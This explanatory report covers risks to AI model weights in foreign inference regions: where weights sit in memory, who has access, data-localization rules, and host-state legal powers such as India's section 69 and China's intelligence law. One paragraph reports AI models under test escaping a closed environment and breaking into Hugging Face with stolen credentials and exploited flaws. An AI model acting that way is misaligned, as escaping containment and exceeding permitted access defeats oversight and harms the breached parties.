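# Host-country legal orders and physical access as risks to AI model weights in new inference regions

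## What does opening an inference region place in another country?

An inference region is a data center, or a group of them in one area, where a trained AI model answers users' requests. AI developers open these regions abroad to be closer to customers, to satisfy local rules, or to get power and building permits more easily. The machines in a region need a complete working copy of the model to answer requests. That copy sits on the territory of one state (the host state), while the company that made the model has its headquarters in another (the home state). The host state has courts, police and intelligence services, and some of the people who maintain the machines live under their authority. How much does this add to the danger the model already faced at home?

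Opening an inference region in another country places the model's weights there. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them more plainly as billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that represent what the model knows. Inference happens after training, when software uses these numbers to compute an answer to a user's request without changing the weights. A copy here means a full set of weights that machines can run. A large model does not fit on one chip, so a single copy usually spreads over several, and a busy region runs many identical copies at once.

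A thief needs only one copy of the weights, and a small foreign region holds the same weights as headquarters if it serves the same model, though a developer can keep its best model out of the region. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), US senators compared stealing weights to stealing a finished product, whereas other espionage yields a blueprint. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the RAND study, as quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), the weights could in some cases let a malicious actor use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. The thief would still need suitable chips, serving software and people who can run both, which a state has or can rent but a lone criminal may not.

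A developer that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it loses these controls over anyone who has the weights and runs them on other machines. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to pose risks similar to those of openly published ones, possibly without any of the mitigations, because a thief has no reputation or license to lose. They also point out that nobody can recall weights once they are public. The same must be true of a stolen copy that the thief keeps private.

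A company can keep model weights on a few well-guarded servers, which helps it defend them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the know-how behind a model, which exists in documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are also too large for anyone to memorize. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives their size as terabytes and calls them "uniquely defensible assets" for that reason. Each new region reduces this advantage, because the weights must be protected in one more place.

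### The path of one copy

When a developer in the United States rents machines in a data center abroad, the weights begin as a checkpoint, a saved file of the finished model. In a careful deployment, the developer encrypts the file, sends it over the network to storage in the region, and keeps the key elsewhere. Someone who steals the disks at this stage can't use the weights.

When a server starts up, it requests the decryption key from the system that holds it. The developer can make release of the key depend on attestation, a signed statement from a chip identifying the hardware and software in use. Key custody (who holds the key, and in which country) can therefore stay with the developer at home. But releasing the key still puts either the key or the decrypted weights on a machine in the host country. The developer can later refuse further requests or switch the service off, but neither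 step removes copies of the weights that someone has already made.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the rest of the path. Once, at startup, the server moves the weights from its main memory, across an internal link, into the memory of the accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. The weights stay there for as long as the service runs, and the chips read them again at every step of every answer. In an ordinary deployment, the weights cross the link unencrypted. They are also stored in accelerator memory as plaintext, because decrypting them at each read would slow the chips prohibitively. Confidential-computing hardware can encrypt the link and stop outside software from reading the memory, but on current accelerators the stored bits remain plaintext even then.

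So a region that serves one model for six months holds a readable copy in the host state for roughly six months. Jain and colleagues argue that this makes inference more exposed than training, during which the weights keep changing and stay inside a few tightly run clusters. They propose a defense that scrambles the layout of weights in memory, so they have some reason to emphasize the exposure. But their account of loading describes how common serving software works and does not depend on the proposal.

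### Who is near the copy

Within one region, one company may own the building, another (the operator) may run the machines, and the developer may run its software on them. In the rented arrangement that Jain and colleagues describe, the developer controls a virtual machine (a walled-off share of a server) or a whole bare server, along with everything that runs inside it, while the operator controls the physical servers, the links between chips and the network. Developers differ in how much of this they own, so the table gives a typical division of access.

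| Who | What they can normally reach | What stands between them and the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Halls, power, cooling, outer doors | Locked cages and racks; no login to the machines |
| Operator's administrators and technicians | Servers, links, the management network, the software that divides a server among customers | The operator's access rules and logs; confidential computing, where the region has it |
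| Developer's engineers | The serving software and, for a few of them, the weights and keys | The developer's own access controls |
| Repair contractors | Opened machines and replaced parts, during short visits | An escort; encrypted disks; memory that loses its contents without power |
| Guards | Doors, visitor lists, cameras | No login and usually no technical training |

Of the people who don't work for the developer, the operator's administrators have the closest access to the weights. US senators evidently had them in mind in April 2026 when they questioned Amazon, which is among other things a cloud operator. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes two of their questions, one about how the company vets and monitors people in privileged roles and one about how many Chinese nationals on its staff have direct or indirect privileged access to weights. Until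 Amazon's answers are public, the questions are evidence only of the senators' concerns.

The people at the bottom of the table matter for a different reason, which is their physical access. A guard who can't read a server's memory can still let in someone who can, and a contractor making a legitimate repair has an excuse to open the case. IAPS counts weaknesses like these, where several vendors share responsibility for defense, among the most urgent to fix.

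### Three routes through the host country

The host state can issue a lawful-access order, which is a binding demand that a company hand over data, decrypt it or help the state obtain it. The order applies to anyone with a legal presence in the country, which may include the operator, the landlord or the developer's local subsidiary. Encryption does not prevent compliance if the recipient can access the key or the memory where the data is unencrypted. Whether such an order can cover model weights depends on the country's statutes, but the state needs no technical skill to obtain data this way.

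Physical access to the hardware is another route to the weights. Anyone who enters the data hall, whether through seizure, with the landlord's consent or by breaking in, can attach equipment to the links or the accelerators, or remove machines. Jain and colleagues place this attacker entirely below the software layer, so the developer's own programs may not detect anything unusual. Physical access also weakens the protection that the weights' size provides. Sending two terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes about four and a half hours, during which a watchful network team might notice, but someone on site could carry the same data out on a pocket-sized drive.

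The remaining route is pressure on staff, which requires neither a statute nor a break-in. The senators' letter cites a report's finding that people with family or financial ties to mainland China are especially vulnerable to intimidation by its government. An employee who lives in the host state by definition has similar ties to that state. The state can also combine routes, for example by legally ordering a technician to let its own specialists in.

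Unlike all of these, remote hacking works from anywhere. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, triggering ‘unprecedented’ breach*). According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models exploited an unknown flaw in a package installer, worked their way to a machine with internet access, and then used stolen credentials and further flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. The breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The country where the servers stood made no difference. A developer that never opens a region abroad still faces this kind of attack, although each added region gives attackers another system to try.

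Defenders also have to plan for more than remote intrusion. The RAND study covers 38 distinct attack vectors, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND described them as ranging from basic social engineering to a military takeover. Location makes a large difference to some of these and almost none to others. The home state has the same three routes to the copies on its own soil. A foreign region gives a second state those routes to the copies held there, and that state may have no obligations to the developer.

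IAPS expects constraints on energy and permits to push many AI data centers outside the West, "where they will be especially vulnerable to attacks." This is a judgment, formed with the help of 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It is not based on a comparison of incident counts abroad and at home, because hardly any incidents are on record.

### The record of weight theft

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and later reports do not clearly overturn this. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story from about the end of September 2026, Alper wrote that few cases are known in which malicious actors stole weights. This implies that there have been some, but the claim comes with no example. The story reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman,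 had just written to five American AI companies to ask for data on every known attempt to access their weights, which suggests that no public register of such attempts exists.

The thefts and suspected espionage that became public in 2026 involved things other than model weights. In May, a group called TeamPCP took 450 repositories of source code and training data from the developer Mistral AI, according to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). That entry is an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, so its details should be treated with caution. It mentions no weights, and Mistral said its core systems were unaffected. In October, US agents arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge concerning the interception of conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*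 (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites a court filing alleging that the man, an engineer, often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to hire him for an AI company about to start up in Saudi Arabia. If these allegations are true, a foreign connection reached into a developer's headquarters without any region abroad being involved. The same article reports that some employees had long thought OpenAI's controls so lax that foreign governments could learn about its technology with relative ease. The company replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and states. Either way, the risk of a new region has to be compared with a risk at home that is not zero.

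In distillation, a firm sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This also gives a rival something like the original, but the result is an imitation, and the method doesn't require access to the weights or depend on where they are stored. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

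The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that weight theft is rare, and it offers no base rate for how often a host state would attempt it. Digital theft leaves the original in place, so the victim may never find out. Victims that do find out may not report it. IAPS notes that most AI companies have no duty to report incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. A host state that obtained a copy through a secret order would have even less reason to disclose it. Bengio and colleagues also cite research indicating that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

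## Do data-localization rules require the weights to be in the country?

Data-localization rules require certain data to be stored or processed inside a country. They mostly cover records about people and transactions, such as names, messages and account numbers. Model weights are not records of this sort, and they can technically operate on records from elsewhere. For example, a model in one country can process a bank record from another and return an answer without storing the record. Whether a localization rule requires the weights to be in the country depends on which activities it requires there, such as storage or processing.

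### Four kinds of rule

- A local-copy rule requires companies to keep one copy of the data in the country. Other copies may exist abroad.
- A local-storage rule forbids companies to store the data anywhere else.
- A local-processing rule requires the computing itself to happen in the country.
- A local-operator rule requires local people or companies to run the service.

India's rule for payment data combines the two milder kinds. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India ordered payment companies to store all their payment data only in India, and gave them six months to comply. Scroll.in's *Payments can be processed abroad but data should be stored in India* gives the purpose as "unfettered access" for supervision, and notes that the order did not mention processing abroad. In June 2019 the bank's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2019) clarified that companies may process payments outside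 India, but must then delete the data from the foreign systems and bring it back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier. For cross-border payments, companies may also keep a copy of the domestic part abroad, which makes that clause a local-copy rule.

Suppose an Indian bank checks card payments for fraud with a model that runs in Singapore. Each prompt contains the customer's name, the account details and the amount, all of which the rule covers. The model answers within seconds and the bank stores the result in India. This satisfies the text of the rule as long as all copies of the prompt in Singapore are deleted within a day. If the model provider kept prompts for a month to look for abuse, the bank would be in breach, but the provider could fix this by deleting them sooner, without moving the weights. The central bank wrote its answers with card schemes and payment gateways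 in mind, so a regulator might interpret them differently for AI.

A local-processing rule has a different effect because inference is processing. The prompt and the weights have to be in the same machines, so if the prompt may not leave the country, the weights must be there too. Some customers evidently face such rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centers into areas called Regions. AWS's *Regional availability by models* recommends the strictest of three options "when regulations require strict single-Region data processing." It doesn't name a regulation, however, and a seller's advice is weaker evidence than a statute.

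Even a local-processing rule only restricts where customer data can be processed, and doesn't require the developer to put its weights in the country. The developer can stay out of the market or place only a weaker model there. The permitted territory may also be larger than one country. AWS treats the EU as a single geography for data processing, so a company in Milan can use a model in Stockholm without its prompts leaving the EU.

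A local-operator rule is mainly about who runs the system and only secondarily about where it runs. TechTarget's *Sovereign AI requires extending governance to AI layer* quotes Alistair Macrae of the security company e2e-assure, who wants buyers to ask who holds the encryption keys, who manages the machines and who gets paged when something breaks. In principle, a local company could pass this test while running servers abroad. But when a customer demands both local operators and local processing, as buyers of a sovereign cloud often do, the weights end up in the country and partly in the care of people the developer does not employ.

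### What providers sell

AI companies now sell the location of storage and the location of inference as separate products. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* distinguishes data residency, which controls where the company stores prompts, outputs and conversation history, from inference residency, which controls where its Claude models process requests. OpenAI makes the same distinction and defines inference residency as running the model on a customer's content exclusively in the region. Only inference residency implies that the weights are in the country.

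OpenAI offered local data storage before local inference. It introduced data residency in Europe in February 2025 and extended it that October to nine more countries, including India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). A customer in Tokyo could then store its files in Japan but could not have the model process them there. VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* reported that OpenAI offered inference residency only in the United States at the time. OpenAI added inference residency in Europe in January 2026.

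The UAE followed in August. According to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*, ChatGPT's business and education customers there can have their prompts and files processed only on chips inside the country. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reports that the option also covers customers who call OpenAI's models from their own software. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had offered only file storage in the UAE, but processing prompts there means it must also keep a working model in the country.

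Anthropic's own service offers less choice. Anthropic's *資料駐留*, a Chinese-language page of its documentation, lists two settings for inference. The "us" setting keeps inference on American infrastructure, while the default, "global", lets it run wherever capacity is available. Storage has a separate setting, and its only option in May 2026 was the United States, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*. Customers who want another location have to go through a cloud company. Anthropic lists regional options in Europe, Canada, the United States and Asia-Pacific through AWS, Google and Microsoft, though not every cloud covers every region.

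A buyer has to check such lists model by model. Anthropic names Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India among the countries with regional data residency, and says that regional deployment gives access to the same frontier models. But AWS's *Claude Opus 5*, the documentation for a model launched in July 2026, lists only worldwide routing for customers in Tokyo, Seoul, Singapore and Mumbai. Regional routing may be available there on Google's cloud or for other models.

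| Product | Where inference runs | Does it put weights in the customer's country? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI data residency alone, for example in Japan | Not fixed | Not required |
| OpenAI inference residency in the UAE | In the UAE | Yes |
| Anthropic's own service, default setting | Any available location | Not required |
| Anthropic's own service, "us" setting | In the United States | Only for American customers |
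| AWS In-Region | In the Region that the customer picks | Yes, if the Region is there |
| AWS Geographic | In one of several Regions, for example across the EU | Somewhere in the geography |
| AWS Global | In any supported commercial Region | Not required |

### Claude in the UAE and Bahrain

The difference between these products is easy to miss in an announcement. AWS opened Bedrock, its service for accessing models from several developers, in its UAE Region on September 29, 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock now available in the Middle East (UAE) Region*, 2025). In February 2026 it added five Claude models for customers in the UAE and Bahrain. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference for Anthropic’s Claude models* describes them as "now available on Amazon Bedrock" in the two Regions. A reader could easily conclude that Claude's weights were now in the Gulf.

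The way AWS routes requests suggests that data-localization rules do not require the weights to be in the country. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* distinguishes a source Region, where the customer's request enters AWS, from a destination Region, where AWS can send it for processing. For the Gulf launch, AWS named the UAE and Bahrain as sources but listed the destinations only as "Commercial Regions." A request from a company in Dubai enters at the UAE Region and travels over AWS's own network to a Region with spare capacity. The answer returns the same way, and the customer's logs and settings stay in the UAE.

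AWS's model documentation confirms that customers using the UAE and Bahrain Regions could not require local processing. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists only global routing for both Regions, and the same is true for Claude Opus 5. Of the 33 Regions where AWS lists Opus 5, only four (Northern Virginia, Stockholm, Ireland and Melbourne) let a customer keep processing within that Region, and 17 offer only global routing.

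The lack of an In-Region option for Opus 4.6 in the UAE does not show that the weights were never there. Northern Virginia has no such option either, yet AWS names it as a destination for requests from American customers, so the weights must be there. A missing option reflects what AWS sells, which can differ from what its machines hold. The lists of destinations are better evidence because they name the Regions where AWS can process a request. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain appears in any geographic list.

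AWS's wording on the remaining option, global, is loose. In one place AWS says that its destinations "include all commercial Regions", which taken literally covers the UAE and Bahrain. *Global cross-Region inference* refers instead to "supported" commercial Regions, which would allow AWS to leave some out. AWS does not state on these pages where it keeps the weights. Claude requests from the Gulf probably went elsewhere, since AWS had little reason to hold a scarce model in two Regions where it sold no local processing. But the documentation doesn't rule out a local copy, and a developer assessing its exposure would need the answer from AWS in writing.

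AWS said in its February announcement that it does not store customer data in a destination Region, but it warns in its general documentation that it may store prompts and outputs in some destination Regions to detect abuse. The Indian bank from the earlier example would need to resolve this discrepancy before sending any payment data through the global option.

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS facilities in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). A second group of Bahraini data centers failed in April, which took the whole Bahrain Region offline. In September AWS gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE's three zones, so customers who had kept their only copy there lost it. Claude's weights were probably abroad, where the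 strikes could not damage them. AWS still lists Opus 5 as available in the Bahrain Region, although the model came out three months after the Region went offline.

The UAE generally has strict rules on where domestic companies keep data, but industry insiders said it let some of them move data abroad while AWS made repairs, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. A state can waive a localization rule in weeks, but a developer that had already placed weights in the country to comply with it could not be sure of getting every copy back.

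### The cost of serving from abroad

The obvious objection to serving from abroad is delay. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, and Frankfurt is roughly 5,000 kilometers from Dubai, so a round trip takes at least 0.05 seconds. Cables take detours and routers add time, so double that, 0.1 seconds, is a fairer guess. Northern Virginia is about 11,000 kilometers from Dubai, and doubling the minimum for that distance gives 0.22 seconds.

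A model takes much longer than that to write an answer. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The time for an answer is the wait for the first token plus the number of tokens divided by the number produced per second. Network delay is added once per request, because tokens stream at the same pace from any distance. The table assumes a wait of 0.5 seconds and a speed of 70 tokens a second. Both vary considerably between models, so the results are only rough estimates.

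| Task | Time with a nearby model | Added from 5,000 km | Added from 11,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer of 700 tokens | 10.5 s | 0.1 s (1%) | 0.22 s (2%) |
| Agent making 50 calls in a row, 350 tokens each | 275 s | 5 s (2%) | 11 s (4%) |
| Code suggestion of 14 tokens while someone types | 0.7 s | 0.1 s (14%) | 0.22 s (31%) |

Few people would notice an extra tenth of a second before a ten-second answer. The delay matters more for code suggestions and live speech, though a developer could put a small, fast model near those users and keep its most valuable one in its home country. Opening a new encrypted connection takes two or three more round trips, but software can avoid most of that delay by keeping the connection open.

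Customers who accept a distant model usually pay less. AWS says global routing saves about 10 percent compared with routing inside one geography. Anthropic's *Data residency* lists US-only inference at 1.1 times the standard rate. For Claude Opus 4.8, a million input tokens cost $5 with global routing and $5.50 with the US restriction, and a million output tokens cost $25 and $27.50. Anthropic explains that regional prices may reflect the cost of dedicated infrastructure. A provider that can use any idle machine in the world needs fewer machines to meet the same peak demand.

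The bigger drawback of keeping the weights abroad is lost customers. A hospital or ministry that must process its data locally cannot buy the service, however fast or cheap it is. Customers who can buy it depend on undersea cables and on the goodwill of the government of the country where the machines are.

### Which demands move the weights

Local-copy and local-storage rules can force a developer to keep shorter logs abroad and to store user data in the country, but they don't require the model to be there. A developer that wants business covered by a local-processing rule must put weights in the country, and may need more copies than average demand suggests. Macrae told TechTarget that a system violates residency requirements as soon as it sends overflow requests to another region at peak load. To comply at all times, the developer needs enough local machines loaded with the weights to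 handle the busiest hour.

Some buyers go further than any of these rules and ask for the weights. In the same article, Macrae argues that true control requires weights on hardware that the customer's organization owns or operates. Cathal McCarthy of Kore.ai, a company that sells AI agents, lists five separate points of control: the data, the inference, the keys, the software that directs requests and the location of the weights. Both work for companies that sell to worried buyers, so they have an interest in a long list of requirements. But a government that accepts their view can make it a contract requirement without passing a law, and a developer that wants the contract then has to deliver a copy of the weights.

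The Atlantic Council's *Cloudbusting*, by contrast, argues that trust in cloud services should not start with location requirements, and that national policies should favor criteria that verifiably improve customers' security. The paper is concerned with cloud customers, but its argument is stronger for weights, because a local-processing rule protects customers' prompts from foreign handling by exposing the developer's model to one more state. Still, better security criteria will not do much to reassure a government that fears losing access to a foreign service.

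Companies may place weights in a country that has no localization rule because it offers capacity and power. Aaron Bartnick, a technology official in the Biden White House, told The Wall Street Journal that the Gulf states had offered American companies "abundant capital, cheap energy and easy construction." In May 2025 the UAE unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt complex, of which OpenAI was to take one gigawatt. One gigawatt costs at least $50 billion including servers, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times. OpenAI had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to people familiar with the matter, so the inference it already sells in the UAE presumably runs on other machines.

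A site of that size would make sense only if it served users far beyond the UAE. Its operators would want it to run the most capable and most heavily used models, whereas a region built for local compliance can run a less capable model on a few racks. The developer could not avoid the exposure by reading the localization law closely, because the weights would not be there to comply with that law.

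## Which powers of a host state could reach the weights?

Once a working copy of a model is in a country, officials there can try to obtain it using powers meant for other purposes, such as catching criminals, gathering intelligence or supervising banks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) counts these powers among the main risks of building abroad. It warns that even close allies have legal and intelligence systems that don't always align with American interests, but leaves comparing countries to later work.

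A host state could reach the weights through six kinds of power: search and seizure, compelled technical help, a general duty to assist intelligence services, requisition, inspection by regulators, and civil court orders. These powers differ in who can give the order, whether a judge has to approve it, whether it is secret, what the penalty is for refusing, and whether the company can appeal.

### Search, seizure and production orders

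In a search, officials enter a building or a computer system to look for something, and in a seizure they take it away. A production order tells whoever holds an item to hand it over. In ordinary criminal cases, the police or prosecutors usually need a judge's approval, except in emergencies. The target normally learns of the order by the time the evidence comes up at trial, and can ask a court to cancel it. A company that ignores a production order risks a fine, and its managers may risk jail.

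A production order is usually a bigger threat to weights than a seizure of servers, because it can go to someone who has access to the decrypted weights. Police who seize servers get only encrypted disks and blank memory.

Intelligence services have covert versions of these powers. Part 5 of Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (in the copy hosted by GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight) covers "equipment interference", or official hacking. The Secretary of State, a government minister, issues warrants for it to the intelligence services. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve the decision to issue a warrant, though in urgent cases the approval can come afterwards.

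China's rules are looser. Article 16 of the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) allows intelligence officers with the right papers to enter restricted places, question people, and check or take files and other materials. The article leaves the details to state regulations and does not mention a judge.

### Compelled technical help and decryption

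A state can also order a company to help it get into a system or decrypt its data. Section 69 of India's *Information Technology Act, 2000*, as published by the country's Income Tax Department, is unusually explicit about this power. Officials can direct a government agency to intercept, monitor or decrypt information on any computer. Anyone in charge of the computer must then give the agency access to it, help with decryption or provide the stored information. A person who refuses can be imprisoned for up to seven years and fined.

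The government set out the procedure in its 2009 rules, which the Centre for Internet & Society reproduces in *Rules under section 69(2) of the Information Technology Act, 2008* (2009). The order normally comes from the top civil servant in the national Home Ministry or in a state's home department. No judge takes part. In an emergency, the head or deputy head of an agency can approve the operation, but must then report it within three working days and get it confirmed within seven. India's Ministry of Home Affairs (2018) named ten agencies that may use the power, including the Delhi police and the Research and Analysis Wing, India's foreign intelligence service.

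Suppose an American developer serves a model from rented machines in Mumbai and keeps the decryption key in California. India's Home Ministry signs an order, with reasons, against the operator of the machines. A police officer delivers the order, and the operator must acknowledge it within two hours. The operator can hand over the encrypted checkpoint, but the rules require it to decrypt only material that it encrypted itself or whose key it controls. Keeping the key in California is therefore a legal defense as well as a technical one.

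But the operator must also give the agency access to the machines, and the rules allow the agency to install its own equipment there to access stored information. The hardware would determine whether the agency's specialists could extract the decrypted weights from the running machines, but the operator would have no obvious legal ground to keep them out. If the developer had an Indian subsidiary whose engineers held the key, the ministry could order the subsidiary to disclose it.

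An order lasts up to 60 days, and the ministry can renew it up to a total of 180, while copying the weights might take an afternoon. The operator must keep the order strictly confidential, so it probably could not warn the developer. The operator also has no appeal under the rules, though a Review Committee checks the orders and can cancel one and have the copies destroyed. Cancelling an order and destroying the copies works reasonably well for a wiretap, since old phone calls lose value. With weights, the agency may already have shared them with another security agency, as the rules permit for investigations, and the developer could not check that every copy was gone.

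### A general duty to assist intelligence services

India exercises its power through individual orders, which give reasons and have an expiry date. China also imposes a standing duty. Article 7 of its intelligence law obliges any organization or citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies invoke this duty by requiring "necessary support, assistance and cooperation." These agencies include the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police and the military intelligence services.

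These quotations come from a machine translation of the 2017 text. According to China Justice Observer (2020), a website on Chinese law, China amended the law in April 2018, but the site's summary of the amended version still includes the duty in Article 14.

The articles do not require a written order, a judge's approval or a time limit. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the conduct is a crime, and the agency can recommend that their employer dismiss them. Article 27 lets people complain about officers who exceed their powers. The translation uses the words "report or sue", but the article then describes an investigation by the authorities and does not mention a court hearing.

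*Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) calls the law's obligations "ill-defined and open-ended." The agency making a request also decides what help is necessary, although Article 7 demands help only "in accordance with the law." Article 19 forbids officers to abuse their powers or leak trade secrets, but a ban on leaks would not stop the agency from keeping a copy of the weights for its own use.

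American developers are unlikely to open inference regions in China. The duty still matters to them because Article 7 covers Chinese organizations and citizens and is not limited to Chinese territory, and Article 10 provides for intelligence work abroad. If a Chinese company built or ran a data center in a third country, the weights there could be exposed to both Chinese law and the host country's law. China might find it hard to enforce the duty abroad, but it could pressure the company's headquarters. The law could also apply to Chinese citizens working for a foreign company.

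### Requisition and emergency seizure

In a requisition, the state takes or borrows private property for public use and usually pays for it. Many countries allow this in war or disaster. The government or the army typically gives the order without asking a judge. The owner will almost certainly notice, but often can sue only for more money. Refusing rarely helps, because soldiers or police can take the property anyway.

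Under Article 17, China's intelligence agencies can requisition vehicles, communication tools, sites and buildings in peacetime, and install their own equipment if necessary. They must later return and restore the property, and pay for its use and any losses. The article does not list data or software, but an agency that takes over a data hall controls the machines inside, and after returning the building it could still keep any copy of the weights it had made.

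A host state might want to keep the service running more than it wants a copy of the weights. A government that depended on a foreign model for its hospitals or its army, and feared that the developer would cut it off, could seize the machines to keep them going. The developer could refuse to release the decryption key again, so the service would fail at the next restart. Until then, officials would control machines holding the decrypted weights and would have a strong reason to save a copy.

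### Regulators and civil courts

Regulators inspect companies to check that they follow their industry's rules. They can usually ask for documents or visit an office without a judge's approval, though they may need it to enter by force. The company knows about the inspection, but the regulator normally keeps the findings confidential. A company that refuses can be fined or lose its license, and it can generally appeal to a court or tribunal.

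A regulator can inspect a model without endangering its weights. To check whether the model gives dangerous advice, it can send questions through the ordinary service or watch engineers run tests at the developer's offices. The risk begins when the regulator demands a copy for its own machines, which are probably less secure than the developer's. The regulator may also have no authority over the developer. India's central bank, for example, supervises banks and payment companies, and a bank that only rents access to a model has no weights to hand over.

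Civil courts are different because a private party can start a case. A judge makes the order, usually in public. A company that disobeys can be held in contempt of court, which may lead to fines, seizure of assets or jail for its managers. The company can usually appeal, but may have to comply first.

A publisher suing a developer in the host state for copying its books might ask the court to let its experts examine the model for passages from them. A careful judge could require them to do this on the developer's own machines and keep what they see secret, but judges have some discretion here, and few have dealt with an asset of this kind. Insolvency could also put the weights at risk. If the local operator went bankrupt, a court-appointed administrator would take control of its servers. The weights would still belong to the developer, but the administrator might keep the machines running,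 let some of the security staff go and look for a buyer, perhaps a company the developer would never have chosen.

### Do weights count as information?

Most laws on access to data predate the idea of stealing an AI model. Lawmakers wrote them with phone calls, emails and criminal records in mind, so it is unclear whether they cover the weights of a company's own model.

Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act probably covers model weights. It applies to "any information generated, transmitted, received or stored in any computer resource." The Act defines information to include "codes, computer programmes, software and databases." It defines data as a representation of information, knowledge or instructions that a computer processes, and expressly includes data stored in the computer's memory. Model weights fit this definition easily, even while they are loaded in an accelerator.

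The procedural rules leave some room to argue about whether they cover weights, because they often refer to communications. They define a "decryption key holder" as someone with a key to encrypted information "relating to direct or indirect communications." The developer could argue that weights are not communications. The government could reply that the rules define communication as the transmission of information "in some manner", and that the developer transmitted the weights when it sent them to Mumbai. The rules also require an order to describe information sent to or from particular people, or relating to a particular subject, and "the weights of this model" would arguably be a particular subject.

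Section 69's limited purposes give the developer a better argument. Officials may use the section only for national security, defense, public order, friendly relations with other states and the investigation of crimes. Giving a model to a local competitor is not one of these purposes. But an order only has to be "necessary or expedient" for one of them, and a government that wanted the model for its army could plausibly cite defense.

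British law has even plainer wording. *Warrants under this Part*, section 99 of the Investigatory Powers Act, allows interference with any equipment to obtain communications, data about the equipment or "any other information." The last phrase seems to cover more than things similar to the first two, since Parliament had already listed those and then added "any". Here too the limits come from the warrant's purpose. The grounds listed in GUARDINT's copy of the Act include national security and the prevention or detection of serious crime.

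China's intelligence law has no comparable clause. Article 14 requires people to give support, assistance and cooperation without naming any kind of data, so copying a file would count as assistance. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence center, finds the same breadth in China's revised counterespionage law, which extends espionage from state secrets to any documents, data, materials or items related to national security interests, without defining those interests. NCSC concludes that China's laws give the Chinese government wider legal grounds to access and control data held by American companies in China. The center exists to warn companies about foreign spies, so it is likely to read a rival's laws pessimistically, but the text largely supports its reading here.

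Lawmakers can regulate model weights by name. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) reports that the Biden administration created the first export control on advanced model weights, and that the United States rescinded it in May 2025. Older laws that don't name weights may still cover them, because a legislature writes "any information" to avoid having to list every future kind.

### American law and section 702

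Although many leading developers are based in the United States, it is a host state for developers from other countries. A French company that serves its model from rented machines in Virginia is in the same position as an American company that does so in Mumbai.

The best-known American access power is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification with rules for choosing targets and handling data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The government can then send directives to service providers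 without a separate court order for each target. A provider can challenge a directive before this court, which can hold the provider in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply.

Section 702 is much narrower in scope than the Indian or British powers. Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* explains that providers must help the government obtain "target communications", and that the court has approved collection on terrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade. An American developer's weights are not the communications of a foreigner abroad, so section 702 does not seem to reach them. But if a foreign target uses an American chatbot, the prompts and answers are plausibly communications that the provider must hand over.

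The French company's case is less clear. It is foreign and sends its checkpoint to Virginia over a network, so the government might call the transfer a communication. The government would also have to connect the company to one of the approved subjects, which would be hard for an ordinary business but easier for one owned by a foreign government.

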